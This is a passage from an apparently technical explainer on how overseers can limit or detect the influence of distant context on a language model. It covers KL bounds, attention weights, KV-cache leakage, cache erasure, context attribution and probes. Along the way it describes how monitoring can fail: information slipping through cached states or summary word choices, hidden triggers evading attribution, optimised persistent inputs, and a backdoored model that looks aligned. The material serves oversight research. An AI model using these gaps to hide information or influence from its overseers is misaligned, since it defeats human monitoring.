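| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits |

In every row, the phrase completely determines what the agent does. A low average can therefore mean either that the distant text has little influence or that it has total influence on rare occasions.

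The bound also covers only information that affects the output. A model could infer from a distant passage that it is being tested and still assign the same output probabilities as it would without the passage, in which case the KL divergence would be zero.

Models store information that their text doesn't show. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, summarise each block and continue with only the summaries visible. They then inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block. The block's summary was unrelated to the passcode, but a small classifier could identify the digits from the summary's keys and values with 65 per cent accuracy in one model and 71 per cent in another, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Later tokens can attend to those keys and values, so information missing from the summary's text could still affect what the model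 writes next.

### Why small attention weights give no limit

Attention weights take less computation to collect than KL divergences. The weight on any one distant token is often tiny, but many tiny weights can add up. If 10,000 tokens each have a weight of 0.00005, together they receive half of a head's attention. In *OpenAttention*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the "tail" of tokens that a sparse-attention method would leave unread, using two attention heads and texts of about 32,000 tokens. Covering 90 per cent of the tail's weight took 3,562 tokens in one head and 6,178 in the other. According to *ResKV* (2026), too, low-scoring tokens can carry substantial weight in total.

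Ignoring the tail can hurt performance. On a set of difficult long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0 with full attention, but 48.2 with the best earlier method that read 1 per cent of the cache. Yu and colleagues' method scored 86.3 while reading the same share, partly by representing the unread tokens with a few averages. It also chooses which tokens to read differently, so the averages may not explain the whole improvement.

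A token's attention weight is also a poor measure of its contribution. *Focus Matters* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, the quarter of image tokens with the least attention contributed more to the attention output than their weight suggested. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compared the attention that each of 448 heads gave to certain names with how much an effect of those names shrank when that head's output was replaced by its average. The rank correlation was 0.01, so the weights barely predicted which heads mattered, although they predicted fairly well which layers did.

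Later layers can also amplify a small difference. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, asked whether attention has a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times as much. They proved that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof is easiest to follow when each token's state is a single number. If the current token's state is x, the attention weight on token j is proportional to

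exp(a × x × x(j))

where a is fixed by the model's weights. At x = 0, all the scores are zero and each of the n tokens gets a weight of 1/n. The rate at which the output changes with x is then

a × (variance of the tokens' states) + 1/n

Suppose a is 1, and the text contains 1,000 other tokens, half with a state of 10 and half with a state of −10. At x = 0 the two halves cancel and the output is 0. Raising x to 0.01 tilts the weights slightly towards the positive tokens, and the output rises to about 1, a change a hundred times larger than the change in x, although no token has much more than 0.1 per cent of the weight. Distant text could have caused the original change of 0.01 in an earlier layer, through an equally small weight.

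Real models normalise their vectors before attention, which keeps the inputs within a fixed range, so there is a finite limit on how much each layer can magnify a difference. But the limit for a stack of layers is the product of the layers' limits, which quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each layer can at most double a difference, the limit for ten layers is about a thousandfold.

An attention weight measured on one text doesn't show what the weight would be on another. A head may give a position almost no attention because the token there doesn't match its query, but give that position nearly all its attention when another text puts a different token there.

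### Average use and the worst case

Measurements on ordinary text can also underestimate how sensitive attention may become. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proved that, for input vectors of limited magnitude, an attention layer's sensitivity grows at most as the square root of the text's length. Sensitivity grew roughly as the fourth root on ordinary text in the older models BERT and GPT-2, and as the square root on inputs designed to be difficult. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies sensitivity by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 in the worst case.

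The KL bound is also an average, but it limits how often large effects occur. If the average divergence is 0.01 nats per conversation, at most 1 conversation in 100 can have a divergence above 1 nat. This limit applies only to conversations drawn from the same source as the tests, and the overseer has to estimate the average from a sample. If the overseer found no distant influence in 3,000 random test conversations, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations. A model that handles a million similar conversations a day could still be influenced this way in nearly a thousand of them.

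People can also choose inputs that make rare behaviour common. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that an input normally stopped influencing the model once the model could no longer attend to it, but inputs optimised to persist kept their influence in up to about 90 per cent of trials.

Redundancy can hide influence even in a large and varied test, as it did in the toy network with two redundant inputs. If the same instruction appears in both the distant and the recent text, the KL bound is correctly zero, because the distant copy adds no information to the text the model kept. In a later conversation without the recent copy, the distant copy may determine the answer.

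Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, treat this as an advantage. Their scoring method credits each part of a prompt only for information that the other parts don't supply, so that repeating a claim doesn't make it look more important. In their example, two people tell a traveller to turn left, and they want the first to get most of the credit. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero in the ideal version of the method, so if a harmful instruction appeared twice, an overseer using the scores to look for its source would find none.

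Changing the prompt can make unused text important. A model continuing a novel may not need the first chapter, but it would need that chapter to answer a question about it. Further training can have the same effect even if the prompt stays the same. If reinforcement learning rewards an agent for acting on a cue in old tool output, the agent may learn to look for it, and measurements made before the training would no longer apply. An overseer can repeat the tests after every update, but would still need to know which prompts to include.

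### Cutting off access

The most reliable way to limit what a model reads is to withhold the text. If a model never receives a passage, or anything derived from it, the passage can't affect the output, whatever the prompt or weights. Hiding a passage partway through a run is less reliable, because the KV cache entries for later tokens can still contain information from it, as they did in DeLise and Cromelin's tests.

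Kontonis and colleagues tested how much information survives masking. After the model had summarised the block containing the passcode, the software masked that block, and the model continued to later blocks and summaries. The next summary had no direct access to the passcode, but a classifier still identified the passcode's digits from that summary's keys and values 26.7 per cent of the time in Qwen3-8B and 23.0 per cent in Qwen3-32B. On a summary written before the passcode appeared, the classifier scored exactly the 10 per cent expected by chance, so the information must have passed through the cache.

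The hidden information also seems to help the model. When Kontonis and colleagues kept the text of every summary but recomputed its keys and values without access to the original blocks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had trained with keys and values computed from the full blocks, so the recomputed ones were unfamiliar. The competition also had only 30 problems.

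To remove a passage completely, the software has to recompute every token after it. Deleting 100 tokens near the start of a 30,000-token text means processing almost the whole text again. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method that replaces the passage's keys and values with learned ones designed to counteract its effect. As texts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time this method took rose by 30 per cent, while the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold. On the tasks it was trained for, the method worked nearly as well as recomputation. But it leaves the states of later tokens unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that the passage has no influence.

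| Method | What can still carry the passage's information | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the passage or delete its cache entries | The states of all later tokens, and text written after it | Very little computation |
| Replace its cache entries with learned ones | The same states and text, partly counteracted | Training, and a short extra run |
| Recompute everything after it | Text that someone or some model wrote after reading it | Processing all the later text again |
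| Start again from a written summary | The words of the summary | Writing the summary, and losing detail |

Models can often work from a text-only summary with little loss of accuracy. Belcak and colleagues found that strong models lost at most a few points. A summary also puts a firm limit on how much information gets through. The summaries in Kontonis and colleagues' training data averaged 194 tokens, and at 17 bits per token, a summary of that length can carry at most about 3,300 bits. That is tiny compared with the cache but more than enough for a password. The model that writes the summary has processed the full input, and it can pass on one bit just by choosing between two equally good words.

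Someone therefore still has to check the summary. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the related point that a monitor of reasoning text can succeed only if the text carries information about the output beyond what the prompt reveals, and that a monitor of limited ability may fail even then.

Enforced limits also depend on knowing the architecture. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how undisclosed connections in the cache could defeat a limit on hidden computation.

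### Checking a particular output

An overseer who can't withhold the text can still test whether it influenced a specific output. Running the model once more without the text gives the KL divergence for that prompt, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on an average over other prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is k nats, the probability of any given action differs between the two runs by at most √(k/2). This limit is 10 percentage points when k is 0.02 and is no longer useful when k is 2 or more.

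Finding out which part of the text was responsible takes more computation. The usual method, leave-one-out attribution, removes one token or passage at a time and records the change, so testing each of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the effects together in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. Their method gives every token a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), then combines backpropagation with random changes to all the numbers at once to estimate each token's effect.

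For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and doesn't depend on the length of the text. Leaving aside a constant factor, this is about 215 runs for an error of 0.01 and 2,600 for an error of 0.001. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

The guarantee applies only if the model is stable, which roughly means that effects that depend on many tokens acting together shrink quickly as the number of tokens involved grows. The results in Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, but both the model and the retrieval task were small. Stability also depends on how the dials suppress a token. A hidden trigger that works only when several phrases appear together may well violate the assumption, so the guarantee could fail in a case an overseer especially wants to catch. Methods that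 use less compute, based on gradients or simplified models, have no such guarantee, and Liaw and colleagues note that these methods can fail when parts of the context interact.

Even exact leave-one-out results miss duplicates, because the model can use one copy when the other is removed. Removing passages in pairs would catch two copies but not three, and 100 passages form 4,950 pairs. Removing all the distant text at once deals with duplicates inside it, but not with a copy in the recent text.

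These checks also take time, so an agent would have to wait for the result before each important action. They show only what influenced the output under test, so a passage with no effect on one action may still have changed the cached states that the next action depends on.

### Reading the internal states

Examining a model's internal states can reveal information that hasn't yet affected any output. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from states over filler tokens, and similar methods work on some models that reason in hidden vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model that reasons in six such vectors. On a two-step problem, the probes could recover the intermediate result from all six. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee in which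 probes detected misaligned reasoning in a backdoored model whose output looked aligned.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model computed or used what the probe found. Fatima showed this in *When Depth Adds Nothing* with a looped transformer of 2.3 million parameters. Fatima trained it by reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward, then trained probes on its states after every loop. Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

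| What the classifier could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| States after each loop of the trained model | 1.0 |
| States of the same model before reinforcement learning | 1.0 |
| The input embedding alone | 1.0 |
| One bit showing whether the input contained a leak | 0.99 |

The probes needed only to detect the leak in the input, which was there whether or not the model used it. Without the controls, the first row would look like perfect detection of a model exploiting its reward. Fatima concludes that every study of this kind should include a probe on the input. The model was tiny and the exploit was visible in its input, so the result doesn't show that probes fail when a model has to work something out.

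Other controls rule out different errors. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained probes to find which step a looped model had reached in a chain of links, and compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels and with an untrained model. Training on shuffled labels tests whether a probe can score well by memorising its examples, but a probe that copies a fact from the input would still pass. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) treats even a well-controlled probe as weaker evidence than an intervention.

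Looped models can be read more directly, because every loop ends where the model normally produces its output. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) read eight models after each loop without training any probes. In six of them, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens were settled after the first loop, but 73 to 88 per cent of the total change in the output probabilities came after the top token was settled. This method shows which token the model would write if it stopped at that point, but the model's state can also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the next token.

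A probe's accuracy also implies only a minimum amount of information in the states, while the overseer needs a maximum. In Kontonis and colleagues' experiment, a probe identified the masked digits 26.7 per cent of the time, so the states held at least 0.8 of the passcode's 16.6 bits, but a better probe might have found more. If a probe finds nothing, the passage may have left no trace, or the model may have stored the information in a form that the probe can't read.
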